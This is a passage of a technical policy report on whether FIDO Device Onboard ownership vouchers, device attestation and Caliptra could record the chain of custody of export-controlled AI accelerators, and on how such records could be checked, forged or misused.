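The smallest unit a voucher could cover is the **die**, a single piece of silicon. According to AMD, each of its MI350 accelerators contains eight compute dies and two input/output dies in one package. Nobody can practically sell those dies separately once AMD has packaged them, so keeping a record for each die would only add work.

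The packaged module is the natural unit for custody because it is the smallest unit that someone can remove from one server and use in another. Several modules often share a board, but a record for the board would become misleading as soon as someone replaced a module.

The server is the natural unit for FDO. Its device key might sit in a security chip on the main board, in which case the voucher would remain valid even if someone removed all the accelerators. The voucher's device information could describe the machine as an eight-accelerator model, but that would record what the factory built, not which parts are inside now.

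The **rack** is becoming more important as a commercial unit. AMD's Helios rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators and 18 processors, and NAND Research gives a reported list price of $5 million to $5.5 million. AMD says it designed the MI455X specifically for Helios, so a thief might find a loose one harder to use than an ordinary server accelerator. But one record per rack would not show that one of the 72 accelerators was missing. That would be a considerable loss, since the reported price works out to about $69,000 to $76,000 per accelerator, including the rack's other equipment.

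### Accelerators that already have keys

Many current accelerators can identify themselves without FDO by signing a report about their identity and the firmware they are running, a process called attestation. Nvidia supports attestation on its Hopper generation as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's operator. Much of the system is proprietary and lacks a public specification, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together the attestation process from scattered sources.

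Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns from a report, including whether the firmware identifier in the chip's certificate matches the report and whether the signatures on Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware are valid. The list also includes a warning for a certificate that the authority has revoked with the status "hold". If Nvidia were willing, it might use this status to flag a missing accelerator, but only someone who ran the attestation check would see the warning.

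Intel offers a verification service that can check up to eight Nvidia accelerators in one request and returns a separate result for each. An inspector could therefore check every accelerator in the example server at once. Intel forwards the accelerator evidence to Nvidia's service for verification, so the inspector would still depend on Nvidia.

Hopper chips can produce signed attestation reports, so the fact that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't provide cryptographic proof for them appears to be a limitation of the software, not the hardware. This is encouraging for a custody scheme because the smuggling cases involve Hopper chips.

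Someone building a registry would have to choose carefully which of a chip's certificates to record. Many chips use a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which derives keys from a secret in the chip and a measurement of its firmware. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the ConnectX-9 network adapter does this. The factory stores one certificate in write-protected memory, and the adapter generates others each time it starts. In the BlueField-3 network processor, according to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the last two certificates contain hashes of the hardware configuration and the firmware. If a registry recorded those, its entry would no longer match the device after a firmware update. Nvidia's check on the firmware identifier suggests that the same could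 happen with its accelerators, so the registry should record the certificate that the factory installed.

An inspector should also distinguish a failed firmware check from a failed identity check. Nvidia can permanently switch off faulty memory channels in a Hopper accelerator by blowing fuses, which changes the measurements in its attestation report. Nvidia warns that drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change and may report a mismatch. The accelerator is genuine and still has its original key, but a careless inspector might record it as a counterfeit.

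The evidence for AMD is weaker. AMD advertises "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" for the MI350 series and says this feature verifies that a GPU is authentic. That implies a key somewhere in the platform, but it is unclear whether each accelerator can answer an inspector separately. AMD (2026) promises "advanced security" in the newer MI400 series, which is too vague to settle this. A regulator would need AMD to confirm which component holds the key, who certifies it, and whether an outsider can challenge it.

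### Caliptra and its version of ownership transfer

Caliptra could make chip identities more uniform. It is an open-source root of trust, a small security block that designers can build into a processor or accelerator to check its firmware and hold its keys. Caliptra began at the Open Compute Project. The CHIPS Alliance, which develops open-source chip designs, now publishes it and released version 2.0 of the specification in July 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

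A Caliptra chip stores a scrambled 512-bit seed for its device secret in fuses, according to the CHIPS Alliance, and derives its identity keys from that secret. Fuses are write-once memory, so the identity has a permanent basis. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* adds that the fuses also hold attributes of the chip's two original certificates. One uses conventional elliptic-curve signatures, and the other uses ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-DSA would suit a record that had to last for decades, but FDO does not yet support it. A published design is not necessarily used in any particular product, so a regulator would have to ask each chipmaker which accelerators include Caliptra.

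Caliptra's developers are also adding a feature called Device Ownership Transfer, based on a proposal that Hillier and Zhang of Nvidia wrote for the Open Compute Project. In their design, the owner is the party that decides which firmware the device may run. A new owner installs a public key, and the device then accepts only firmware signed with the matching private key. In **volatile** mode, the key is erased when the device loses power. In **locking** mode, the key survives a power cut, and removing it requires authorisation from a second key, which the owner also controls.

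To sell a locked device, the owner unlocks it and returns it to a default state. The buyer can then install a new key without the seller's signature. Hillier and Zhang left out authorisation from one owner to the next because they judged it too burdensome for companies that deploy and retire hardware on a very large scale. The CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* likewise argues that refurbished servers should change hands without any exchange between the old and new owners.

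This is a serious objection to vouchers, which require that kind of authorisation at every sale. Nvidia's engineers know the market well, and Nvidia would have to support any voucher scheme for its own chips. However, the engineers were designing for operators who want to reuse hardware easily. A regulator might reasonably accept some inconvenience to learn who sold a chip to whom, and each accelerator is probably sold only a few times.

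Device Ownership Transfer could still help an inspector. A device can report its current state and hashes of its installed keys, which the inspector could compare with keys that companies had registered. A locked device has only one owner's firmware key at a time, so it could not report two companies' keys as current. But the device keeps no list of past owners, and an owner may choose never to lock it. The vendor can also override the lock during repair, unless the vendor offers a way to disable the override and the owner uses it.

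Caliptra's implementation uses one fuse bit for each change of state, according to the CHIPS Alliance. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so an inspector might be able to tell from the number of used bits that someone had locked or unlocked a chip since the last inspection. The chip would have to expose that number. A higher count would not identify the new owner, but it would give the inspector a reason to ask about the change.

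Hillier and Zhang also outline an arrangement, still under discussion, for rented hardware in which the tenant's key approves the firmware and the owner keeps the key that controls the lock. In the leasing example, the cloud company could hold the firmware key and the leasing company the lock key. The separate keys would distinguish the legal owner from the operator, which an FDO voucher cannot do because it has only one owner key.

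### Where the FDO software could run

An FDO client needs a processor, protected storage for its credentials and a network connection to its owner's server. Accelerators depend on the machine they are installed in for network access, so the client would most likely run elsewhere in that machine.

The onboarding software could run on the **host**, the server's main processor. Microsoft's 4-megabyte firmware prototype would replace the usual 400-megabyte Linux image, which needs its own disk partition. According to the FIDO Alliance, the smaller program also gives attackers less to exploit. Firmware on the host could probably request the accelerators' certificates before an operating system loads, although Microsoft's demonstration did not include this step.

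Another is the **management controller**, a small computer on the server's board that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. It usually has its own network connection and works while the main processor is off. It also has access to some component identities. For example, Nvidia fits some of its equipment with separate security chips and makes their certificates available through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. Those certificates identify the security chips, not the accelerators, so a custody scheme would need the accelerators' certificates as well. The management controller would probably be the most convenient choice for audits, because an inspector could use it without logging in to the customer's system.

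A **network processor** such as BlueField-3 could also run the client, since it has its own processor, network link and certificate chain. But it often comes on a removable card. If the card held the device key, someone could move the card to an empty server, and the voucher would move with it.

FDO allows a client to run entirely in a separate processor of this kind. The maker then has to protect any credentials passed to the main processor, and the FIDO Alliance leaves the method to the maker. In every case the voucher identifies the part that holds the device key, so a custody scheme needs further evidence to connect that part to the accelerators.

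### One voucher or eight?

For the example server, that evidence could be a signed list. The server maker would challenge each of the eight accelerators with a fresh random number, check the responses, and list the eight factory certificates alongside the server's own. It would then sign the list and put a hash of it in the first voucher entry's optional field for extra supply-chain information. FDO does not keep that field confidential, so a hash would avoid revealing the accelerators' identities to everyone who handled the voucher. The FIDO Alliance has not defined any contents for the field, so the industry or a regulator would have to agree on a format.

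An inspector would check the server's voucher, challenge the accelerators and compare their certificates with the list. This method uses keys that Nvidia's chips already have. Its main weakness is that the list describes the server on the day the maker signed it. If a technician replaces a failed accelerator, the list is wrong until someone signs a new one. An owner who sold two accelerators could claim that they had failed and were away for repair, and the inspector could not use the list to disprove it.

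The alternative is a **voucher for each accelerator**. The chipmaker could create it, so the record would start before the server maker received the chip. An owner could also sell one accelerator without affecting the records of the other seven. The chipmaker would have to add an FDO client and storage for its credentials. The accelerator's existing attestation key would not be enough, because FDO requires a signed message in its own format that includes the GUID and a random number from the owner.

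The accelerator's lack of a network connection is a smaller obstacle, because FDO can send its messages through any reliable link and the host could relay them. The owner would also have little to install, since the host's software normally configures the accelerator. But FDO permits onboarding without any configuration from the owner, so the accelerator and its owner could use the protocol just to authenticate each other and renew the voucher. The Alliance would have to extend FDO's scope to endorse this use for custody.

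Using eight vouchers per server instead of one also creates more work. The US government approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. If all of them went into eight-accelerator servers, there would be about 110,000 vouchers with one per server, but nearly 880,000 with one per chip. Storing that many files is easy, but making sure that each seller extends the right ones is harder, and a mistake could leave accelerators in the same server recorded under different companies.

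Neither method proves by itself that the accelerators are in the room. The responses reach the inspector through the server, so a dummy server with a network connection could forward the challenges to real accelerators in another country. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks before sending the challenges, and could verify the responses online later. Opening the case would also help.

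The signed list is the better place to start, at least for Nvidia's chips. A government could ask server makers for it without waiting for a new generation of accelerators, and could index its registry by the accelerators' own keys. If chipmakers later adopted a voucher for each accelerator, they could attach those vouchers to the same keys.

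## Recording each sale as a signed extension

A voucher for each accelerator would let the custody record begin with the chipmaker. Suppose maker M sells an accelerator to server builder S, which installs it in a server. S sells the server to reseller R, and R sells it to operator O. Each seller extends the accelerator's voucher by one entry, so O receives a voucher with three entries. If only the server had a voucher, S would create it, and O would receive it with two entries.

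### Three sales, three signatures

M needs a public key from S before it can record the first sale. The FIDO Alliance then has M extend the voucher as follows:

1. S creates a key pair, or picks one it already has. It sends M the public key and keeps the private key.
2. M computes a hash of the voucher header and the HMAC. It computes another hash of the GUID and the device information.
3. M puts both hashes and S's public key into a new entry. It signs the entry with the private half of the manufacturer key.
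4. M adds the entry to the voucher and sends the voucher to S.

S and R repeat these steps when they sell, except that their first hash covers the previous entry instead of the header and HMAC.

| Sale | Who supplies a public key | First hash | Second hash | Key that signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M to S | S | Header and HMAC | GUID and device information | M's private key |
| S to R | R | M's entry | GUID and device information | S's private key |
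| R to O | O | S's entry | GUID and device information | R's private key |

In the formulas below, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and each seller signs everything in the square brackets. "Extra" is an optional field for additional information.

```
entry 0 = Sign_M [ H(header ‖ HMAC), H(GUID ‖ device info), extra, key_S ]
entry 1 = Sign_S [ H(entry 0),       H(GUID ‖ device info), extra, key_R ]
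entry 2 = Sign_R [ H(entry 1),       H(GUID ‖ device info), extra, key_O ]

entry n = Sign_seller [ H(entry n−1), H(GUID ‖ device info), extra, key_buyer ]
```

The first hash fixes the order of the entries. If someone altered M's entry, its hash would no longer match the one in S's entry. The second hash is the same in all three entries and ties each of them to this accelerator.

The specification is inconsistent about what "entry n−1" includes. The FIDO Alliance tells sellers to hash the whole previous entry, but tells devices to hash only its payload, which excludes the signature. Another line in the device's instructions mentions only the public key. Designers of a custody scheme would have to choose one reading, because software that followed another would reject valid vouchers.

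None of these steps involves the accelerator, which can stay boxed and switched off. In practice S has to unpack it to build the server and will probably test it, but S can sign the entry without onboarding it or powering it on.

The buyer's private key isn't used either. R needs only O's public key, so R's entry does not show that O agreed to buy the accelerator or even knew about the sale. A smuggler could copy a reputable company's public key from another voucher and sign a chip over to that company while shipping it elsewhere. The resale example in the documentation for go-fdo, an open-source library that implements version 1.1 of the FIDO Alliance's specification, shows how little the procedure checks. It is a single command that takes a GUID and a file containing the next owner's public key, and the key in the example is randomly generated and belongs to no company.

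An honest mistake could have a similar result. If a fraudster intercepts O's email to R and replaces O's key with their own, R will sign the accelerator over to the fraudster. R should confirm the key with O through a separate channel before signing.

The number of entries may also differ from the number of sales. The FIDO Alliance has the maker add the key of the furthest destination it knows, which may be the final owner. If O had ordered through R and S before M shipped the chip, M could sign the voucher directly over to O. S and R would then pass it along unchanged, because a company extends a voucher only if the last key in it is its own. That voucher would have one entry for three sales, even though no one had made a mistake or acted dishonestly. A regulator who wanted an entry for every sale would have to prohibit this shortcut.

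### How long a voucher can get

The FIDO Alliance requires every key in a voucher to have the same type, size and encoding as the manufacturer key, so that a simple device needs to support only one kind of signature. If M starts with 384-bit elliptic-curve keys, S, R and O must use them too. A company that keeps its signing keys in secure hardware may have to create a new key for M's products. The rule also prevents a switch to quantum-resistant signatures partway through a voucher's life.

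FDO counts a voucher's entries with an 8-bit number, so a voucher can hold at most 255. The practical limit may be much lower, because the FIDO Alliance lets rendezvous servers refuse long vouchers to protect against denial-of-service attacks, and currently recommends a maximum of ten entries. The three sales in the example fit within that limit, but a server might refuse the voucher of a chip that passed through a dozen brokers before its first onboarding. O could avoid this by running its own rendezvous server with a higher limit.

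Each entry also has to fit into one message, because the owner's server sends entries to the device one at a time. Version 1.1 gives message lengths as 16-bit numbers, so no message can exceed 65,535 bytes. Version 2.0 removes that limit to make room for larger quantum-resistant signatures, but a device can still declare its own maximum. In an application note for version 1.1, the FIDO Alliance recommends that the first entry include the maximum message size the device can accept, and gives 512 bytes as an example. A server's main processor could handle much larger messages, but a small security chip might not.

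A sample voucher in the go-fdo documentation gives an idea of the storage needed. It is 1,444 bytes long and has one entry, which takes up 342 bytes:

- 96 bytes for the two hashes;
- 120 bytes for the next owner's public key;
- 96 bytes for the signature;
- 30 bytes for labels and an empty extra field.

The remaining 1,102 bytes are mostly the two certificates in the device certificate chain. The sample follows version 1.1, but an entry would be about the same size in version 2.0.

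Suppose a registry covers one million accelerators, each of which changes hands four times. Assume that they all use the same kinds of keys and certificates as the sample, that each transfer adds one entry without extra information, and that no accelerator receives a replacement voucher. Each voucher would take up 1,102 + 4 × 342 = 2,470 bytes, and the whole collection about 2.5 gigabytes. Using much longer 3,072-bit RSA keys would bring the total to about 5 gigabytes. Either collection would fit on a cheap memory stick, so storage is not a serious objection to a voucher scheme.

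### What an entry leaves out

R's entry shows that someone with R's private key authorised the holder of another key to take over the accelerator. A customs officer would expect a good deal more from a sales record:

- **Name and address.** The entry contains O's public key and nothing else about O.
- **Date.** The hashes show that R signed after S, but not when. R could sign on the day of the sale or six months later, and the entry would look the same.
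- **Price.** An unusually high price can be a sign of smuggling, but the entry does not include one.
- **Licence.** The entry does not show whether the sale needed an export licence or had one.
- **Location.** The entry gives neither the delivery address nor the country.

An entry also looks the same whether R sold the accelerator, leased it or returned it for a refund. Even a complete list of which company owns which key might not identify the operator. The FIDO Alliance notes that some owners subscribe to a cloud service that controls their ownership credentials. In that case, R would sign the voucher over to the service provider's key instead of O's.

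Most of these omissions suit the companies involved, because vouchers circulate widely. O receives the entire voucher, including entries for sales that O took no part in. If O uses a public rendezvous server, it sends the entire voucher there. The device receives the entries during onboarding, before FDO's own encryption begins. On a plain HTTP connection, which FDO permits, anyone monitoring the network could read them.

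If S signed every sale with the same key, a competitor who collected enough vouchers could estimate how many accelerators S sells and how many go to each reseller. S can avoid this by changing keys, as the FIDO Alliance expects. If S used a new key for each batch, O would learn only that another company had held the accelerator.

A regulator with a private table matching keys to companies could still trace the chips, but only if S registered every key before using it. The registry would therefore have to reject any entry that contained an unregistered key.

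### Three ways to add names

FDO offers three ways to put more information about the parties into a voucher: an optional extra field (OVEExtra), certificates in place of bare public keys, and version 2.0's Name-Owner Match.

| Method | What it can add | Who has to set it up | Main drawback for custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVEExtra | Any data, including dates and licence numbers | The seller, in a format the industry agrees on | FDO does not encrypt it |
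| Certificates | A company name that a certificate authority has checked | The maker, when it creates the voucher | Every later holder sees the names |
| Name-Owner Match | A unique name that can stay the same when a key changes | Certificate authorities that support version 2.0 | The name need not be a legal name |

O can give R a **certificate** that contains O's company name as well as its public key. R signs an entry that includes this certificate and any others linking it to a certificate authority. The authority has to check O's identity only once, instead of at every sale. But every key in a voucher must have the same encoding as the manufacturer key, so R can use certificates only if M chose them at the factory.

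The companies would also need to agree on which certificate authorities to trust. The FIDO Alliance leaves this to them and does not require anyone to check the certificates against a trusted authority. A regulator could publish a list of approved authorities, as long as those authorities checked who owned each company and not just whether it existed. Otherwise a front company could obtain a valid certificate. If O supplied two certificates of the same size as those in the sample, each entry would be about three times as large, and the total for a million accelerators would be roughly 5 gigabytes.

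**Name-Owner Match** identifies an owner by a name in a certificate instead of by a particular key. The FIDO Alliance designed it for cases where the seller does not yet know the buyer's key, or where an outside certificate authority manages keys that change often. Each authority can be limited to issuing certain names. For example, an authority that can issue names ending in `.example.com` might let a subordinate authority issue only those ending in `.site1.example.com`, such as `hostA.site1.example.com` for an owner.

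A stable name would help a custody record survive a change of keys. But the name only has to be unique among those the authority issues. The FIDO Alliance suggests an internal identifier or a customer account number as alternatives to an internet domain name, and a regulator could learn little from either without the authority's records. The authority could also issue a second certificate for O's name to another company, which could then presumably take O's place without a new entry in the voucher.

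**OVEExtra** can hold the date, the licence and the delivery address, which neither certificates nor Name-Owner Match records. It is a list of numbered items that can each contain any data, and the seller's signature covers it along with the rest of the entry. In its application note, the FIDO Alliance anticipates that companies might use it to pass on information about a device's manufacture or storage for quality and warranty purposes. Recording sales would extend that use slightly.

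The FIDO Alliance has not standardised any custody fields, however. It reserves a range of item numbers for its own future use, and companies that invent their own items must choose numbers below −65,535. In the specification, the Alliance encourages companies to share what they build with OVEExtra and offers to help develop standards for it. If chipmakers or a regulator wanted a common custody record, working with the Alliance would be the natural first step.

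In privacy rules published in 2022, the FIDO Alliance advises against using either OVEExtra or certificates in voucher entries unless the onboarding application needs them. Its certification staff review each use, so a custody scheme would have to justify using either one. Under the same rules, personal privacy concerns do not apply to a device known to have no human interaction. An accelerator in a locked data centre comes close to that description, although its users arguably interact with it. Commercial privacy is the more serious concern, and a scheme can address it by keeping most of the record out of the voucher.

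### A minimal record for an export-controlled sale

A seller could encrypt OVEExtra data to keep it confidential, but would then have to get the key to the right people. Alternatively, the seller could follow the FIDO Alliance's suggestion for sensitive information and put only a web address or token in the voucher, releasing the full data over a separate secure connection. R could record its sale to O this way, with the full record in a registry that only the regulator and the two companies could read.

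| Field | Where it is | Contents for the sale from R to O |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | Voucher | 1 |
| Registry | Voucher | Internet name of the registry that has the full record |
| Record number | Voucher | 128 random bits |
| Record hash | Voucher | SHA-384 hash of the full record |
| Device | Registry | Hash of the accelerator's public device key |
| Parties | Registry | Names, addresses and registration numbers of R and O, and their ultimate parents |
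| Transfer | Registry | Type (sale, lease or return) and date |
| Destination | Registry | Street address of O's data centre |
| Export authorisation | Registry | Licence number, or the reason no licence is needed |
| Buyer's acceptance | Registry | O's signature on the five fields above |
| Random value | Registry | 256 random bits |

R would file the full record first, then put the four short fields in OVEExtra and sign the entry. The record hash commits R to every detail in the filed record, so if R later changed the destination, the record would no longer match the hash. Without the random value, a later buyer who suspected that R had sold the chip to O could test that guess by hashing the likely details and comparing the result with the record hash.

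O's acceptance supplies the most important evidence missing from an ordinary entry. If O signs with the private key that matches the public key it gave to R, the signature shows that O has the private key and agreed to the sale. It would not prove delivery, because R would normally sign before or during shipment. O would have to file a separate receipt once the accelerator arrived, and the regulator could follow up on any sale without one.

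The extension omits the price because a regulator rarely needs it to establish who has a chip, and companies keep it confidential. An investigator who needs the price can ask for the invoice.

The part of this record stored in the voucher would take up about 100 bytes. The rest of the entry takes up 342 bytes, so even a device that accepted only 512-byte messages could probably handle it. For a million accelerators with four transfers each, the extra fields would bring the total to about 2.9 gigabytes, not counting the data stored in the registry.

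R could still lie about the destination. Prosecutors allege that the owner of Earthmade gave manufacturers documents with false destinations. A smuggler could enter the same false address in this form, but would then have signed a specific false statement with a registered key. A front company working with the smuggler could sign the acceptance too, so the record must name the ultimate parents, and inspectors would still have to visit some of the addresses.

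### How vouchers travel between companies

S also has to send R the voucher, but FDO does not specify how. The *detailed protocol description* for Secure Device Onboard, Intel's earlier protocol, defines a message that each buyer used to give its public key to the previous owner, who then signed it. Companies using FDO have to arrange both the key exchange and the voucher's delivery themselves, whether by email, a shared folder or a link between their ordering systems.

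The draft Voucher Transfer Protocol would standardise both, but version 2.0 of the main specification still leaves the transfer method open. In March 2026 the FIDO Alliance listed supply-chain resilience among its working group's projects and suggested that vouchers could help companies comply with the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. These aims go beyond onboarding, the only purpose the specification gives for vouchers, and might make the Alliance more receptive to a custody extension.

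fdo-rs' *Ownership Voucher Management API*, a draft from an open-source FDO project, covers the last step, when vouchers reach the owner's server. It lets an authenticated company upload many vouchers at once. The sender should state how many there are, and the server should refuse the whole batch if it counts a different number. The server can also report any voucher whose last key is not the server's. For a sale of 100 accelerators, these checks would catch a reseller that stated 100 vouchers but accidentally sent 99, but not one that deliberately stated and sent 99.

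The draft also requires the server to log who performed each action, but does not require it to keep that information in its database. A regulator could ask for more, because the log would include the date O received the voucher and the account that sent it, neither of which is in the voucher itself.

M could instead keep all the vouchers on its own server and release them on demand. The FIDO Alliance permits this. Later owners and other companies in the supply chain would prove their identity to download the vouchers for devices they have ordered or received. O would still need an entry containing O's key before it could onboard the accelerator, so M would have to sign one or rely on S and R to do so.

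Downloading from the maker would be convenient for a regulator, because M would have a list of its accelerators and who had claimed each one, and could report any still unclaimed after a few months. It would suit R less well, because R's customers would have to identify themselves to M, which could then offer to sell to them directly. An independent registry would avoid this conflict, but someone would have to pay for it. M's list would also become unreliable if O resold the accelerator without contacting M.

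### Delegation and the purchasing office

Suppose O is a large cloud company with data centres in several countries and one purchasing office. The office gives the same public key to every supplier, so all of O's new vouchers end with that key. The office keeps the private key, while local sites install the machines.

O could extend each voucher again, from the purchasing office to the site that will use the machine. The FIDO Alliance considers this cumbersome for large organisations, which often keep equipment in a warehouse and decide where to send it at the last moment. The machine might arrive before O had extended its voucher, or O might redirect it and have to extend the voucher again.

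Version 2.0's delegation avoids this extra work:

1. Each site creates its own key pair and sends the public key to the purchasing office.
2. The office uses the owner key to sign a delegate certificate, which contains the site's public key and a list of permissions. For example, a site may have permission to give a machine new FDO credentials, or only to onboard it and then disable FDO.
3. The site installs a machine. Its server presents the voucher and the delegate certificate, and signs with the site's private key.
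4. The machine follows the voucher to the owner key, checks that this key signed the delegate certificate, and accepts the site's signature in place of the owner's.

The certificate lets the site onboard any machine that supports delegation and whose voucher ends with O's key, not just one machine or shipment. O could move an accelerator from a warehouse in Japan to a data centre in Malaysia, where the new US rule might require a licence, and the Malaysian site could onboard it immediately. The voucher would be the same as if the accelerator had never left Japan. Extending the voucher to the site's key instead would at least have added an entry to investigate.

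Delegation can also extend beyond O's own staff. The FIDO Alliance lets an owner authorise other certificate authorities to appoint delegates on its behalf, which creates a chain of certificates from the owner key to the site. The delegate at the end of that chain could be a subsidiary, a contractor or a tenant, and the voucher would show O's purchasing office in each case.

A regulator could recover some of this information by requiring O to keep its delegate certificates and onboarding logs. Each certificate must have a unique name, and the FIDO Alliance recommends that the name identify the onboarding service, so an auditor could match certificates to sites. Delegate certificates are not part of the voucher, so the auditor would have to ask O for them, and O could leave one out.

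The purchasing office may not have complete records either. When a delegate gives a machine new credentials, only the delegate has the owner's half of them at first. The FIDO Alliance leaves it to the company to store or share them. If O neglects this, its Malaysian site will have what it needs to resell the accelerator with a valid voucher, while head office will have only the old voucher.

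## Checking a voucher and recognising a forged one

Suppose operator O has received the accelerator's voucher from reseller R. The file contains maker M's header and three signed entries, the last of which contains O's public key. O can check from the file alone whether the entries are consistent with each other, but to confirm that M created the voucher, it needs to already know M's key or have the accelerator.

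### Six checks on the file

O can run these checks before the accelerator arrives. The FIDO Alliance's specification describes all of them except the hash comparison in step 5.

1. **Header hashes.** O hashes the GUID and device information in the header, and compares the result with the matching hash in each entry. A mismatch suggests that someone changed the header or copied an entry from another device's voucher.
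2. **Signatures.** O uses M's public key, from the header, to check the signature on M's entry. That entry contains server builder S's public key, which O uses to check S's entry, and so on.
3. **Links.** O hashes the header and HMAC together and compares the result with the hash in M's entry. It then hashes each entry and compares the result with the hash in the next one.
4. **Owner key.** O signs a random number with its private key and verifies the signature with the last public key in the voucher. If this fails, R has signed the voucher over to the wrong key.
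5. **Device certificate.** O follows the certificates from the accelerator's own up to an authority that O trusts. It should also hash the whole chain and compare the result with the hash in the header. Otherwise someone could swap in another device's certificates and the first four checks would still pass.
6. **Revocation.** O asks the issuing authorities whether they have revoked any of the certificates, or downloads their revocation lists.

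The FIDO Alliance requires the owner-key check but only recommends the certificate checks. An owner who distrusts a device's certificates may still onboard it with protective measures and examine it afterwards. That may be sensible for a company with an unfamiliar sensor, but a custody scheme should be stricter because the certificate ties the voucher to one particular chip.

### Who can check what

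The rendezvous server, the accelerator and an outside auditor have access to different evidence.

| Question | Buyer with only the file | Rendezvous server | Device | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the entries fit together? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the first key the maker's? | Only if the buyer already knows the key | Only if it already trusts the key | It can only compare the key with its stored hash | Only if the auditor already knows the key |
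| Is the HMAC correct? | No | No | Yes | Not without the device |
| Does the current holder have the last private key? | Yes, if the key is the buyer's own | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the holder signs a challenge |
| Is the device certificate valid? | Yes, if the buyer trusts the issuer | Yes, if it trusts the issuer | No | Yes, if the auditor trusts the issuer |
| Is this the right hardware? | No | Yes, when the device makes contact | It supplies the proof | Yes, with access to the device |
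| Which company is behind each key? | Only from outside records | No | No | Only from outside records |

A rendezvous server's acceptance of a voucher is weak evidence that the voucher is genuine. The Alliance trusts the server only to store which network address goes with which GUID, and the server's other checks protect the server itself from denial-of-service attacks.

O's main difficulty is verifying the first key, which belongs to the maker. In its application note, the FIDO Alliance says that companies in the supply chain cannot use FDO to verify the data in a voucher unless they have an independent way to verify the maker's key. FDO does not provide one, and the maker need not put its key in a certificate and may change it from time to time.

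Onboarding solves this problem for O. The accelerator compares the first key with the hash it stored at the factory and uses its secret to check the HMAC. If onboarding succeeds, O can conclude that the voucher matches the accelerator. The Alliance calls this using the device as an "oracle".

But by then O has received the accelerator, installed it and probably paid for it. O could hold back part of the payment until onboarding succeeds, but a customs officer with a sealed crate has no equivalent option.

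The confirmation is also hard to repeat. Normal onboarding replaces the HMAC secret and the stored hash, so an auditor who visits a year later cannot check the original voucher against the accelerator. In principle, O could test the voucher without using it up by breaking off the exchange after both sides have authenticated each other but before the new credentials take effect. Otherwise the auditor has to rely on O's logs.

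M could publish a list of its manufacturer keys and the dates when it used them, so that buyers could check the first key before delivery. This would cost little, but anyone could then recognise M's vouchers. If M objected to this, a regulator could keep the list private and answer queries from buyers.

### What security analyses have found

Bussa, Sisto and Valenza (2023) describe their paper, *Formal Verification of the FDO Protocol*, as the first formal analysis of FDO. They modelled the protocol in ProVerif, a program that tries to prove a security property and, if it can't, may return a possible attack. Its proofs are reliable for the model, but some attacks it reports may be false alarms.

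The model assumed that nobody could break the cryptography or interfere with the factory set-up. It allowed many devices but only one manufacturer, one owner and one rendezvous server, and it limited vouchers to three entries. The researchers tested it against three attackers:

- an outsider who could read, change and replay messages;
- the owner of another genuine device from the same manufacturer;
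- a dishonest reseller who bought a device and sold it on.

Neither the outsider nor the other owner could impersonate either side or learn the session key. The other owner's failure is useful for custody because it means a voucher for one genuine accelerator does not work for another.

The dishonest reseller could keep a shortened voucher and use it to take over the device after the sale. Bussa and colleagues say in their abstract that this weakness is similar to one FIDO had already reported. The reseller could also pass off a false device as genuine if the owner did not know the manufacturer's key.

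The researchers did not test these attacks on real software, and their analysis predates version 2.0, which changed the order of proof in onboarding. The attacks probably apply to version 2.0 too, because the device still accepts any properly signed chain that starts with its stored root and ends with the other party's key.

Bussa and colleagues credit Reaz and Wunder with an earlier criticism that FDO trusts the supply chain too much. In *ASOP* (2024), which proposes a different onboarding protocol, Reaz and Wunder also question the FIDO Alliance's intentions in avoiding the elliptic curve Curve25519. This is a suspicion, not an attack, and FDO's curves are widely used US government standards.

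Software can also introduce weaknesses that the protocol does not have. *Security Analysis of FIDO Device Onboading Protocol*, a master's thesis listed by Paderborn University, compares Intel's reference implementation with the one in DEVITY's KEYNOA. It looks mainly for attacks that exploit the formats FDO uses to encode and sign data, and reports implementation-level security gaps. Two programs might read the same malformed voucher differently, which would be a problem for a registry. FDO prescribes a single encoding for its messages and requires every party except the device to check it, and a registry should do the same with vouchers.

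The FIDO Alliance discloses another weakness in the specification. No signature protects the exchange in which a device and an owner agree on a protocol version, so someone on the network could tamper with it. The Alliance therefore forbids owners from using a version they know is vulnerable, even if the device offers no other.

### Altered entries and invented roots

To alter S's entry, for example to remove a reference to an export licence, R would need S's private key, because any change invalidates S's signature. R could re-sign its own entry to repair the link between the two entries, but S's signature would still fail. O could detect the failure from the file alone, reject the voucher, and ask S or M for an unaltered copy. These checks would not reveal a second version of R's own entry or the removal of the latest entries, either of which could leave one chip with two apparent owners.

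Inventing a whole voucher is easier than altering a genuine one. A fraudster can generate three key pairs, write a header, and sign three entries that end with O's real public key. If the fraudster also invents a certificate authority, O can detect the fraud by accepting only authorities it knows. But the fraudster could instead copy the certificate chain from a genuine accelerator's voucher, and the file would then pass all six checks.

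This fraud would fail at onboarding. A genuine accelerator would reject the false root and the HMAC, and a counterfeit would not have the device key that matches the copied certificates. If M had published its manufacturer keys, O could have detected the fraud before paying.

Bussa and colleagues consider it quite unrealistic that an owner would not know the manufacturer's key. They may be right about a company that buys from M's authorised distributors, but are less likely to be right about one that buys through a chain of brokers, or about a regulator who receives vouchers from dozens of server makers.

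### Stolen keys

A thief with S's private key can take any voucher that ends with S's public key and sign the device over to someone else. The signatures are valid, so the voucher passes every check, including the accelerator's. Stealing M's private key could be worse, because M may have used the same key as the root for thousands of devices.

S's own records are the best way to detect the theft. The FIDO Device Onboard project's older guidance strongly recommends logging each use of a signing key and notes that a supplier knows how many vouchers it will extend for each purchase order. If S's log shows 100 signatures but a registry has received 103 entries signed with S's key, someone else probably has the key.

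The project also recommends keeping the key in secure hardware and limiting how long a company uses it, or for how many extensions. If S used a new key for every 100 accelerators, a thief who stole one key could misdirect at most 100. S would have to keep each key until it had sold all the accelerators recorded under it.

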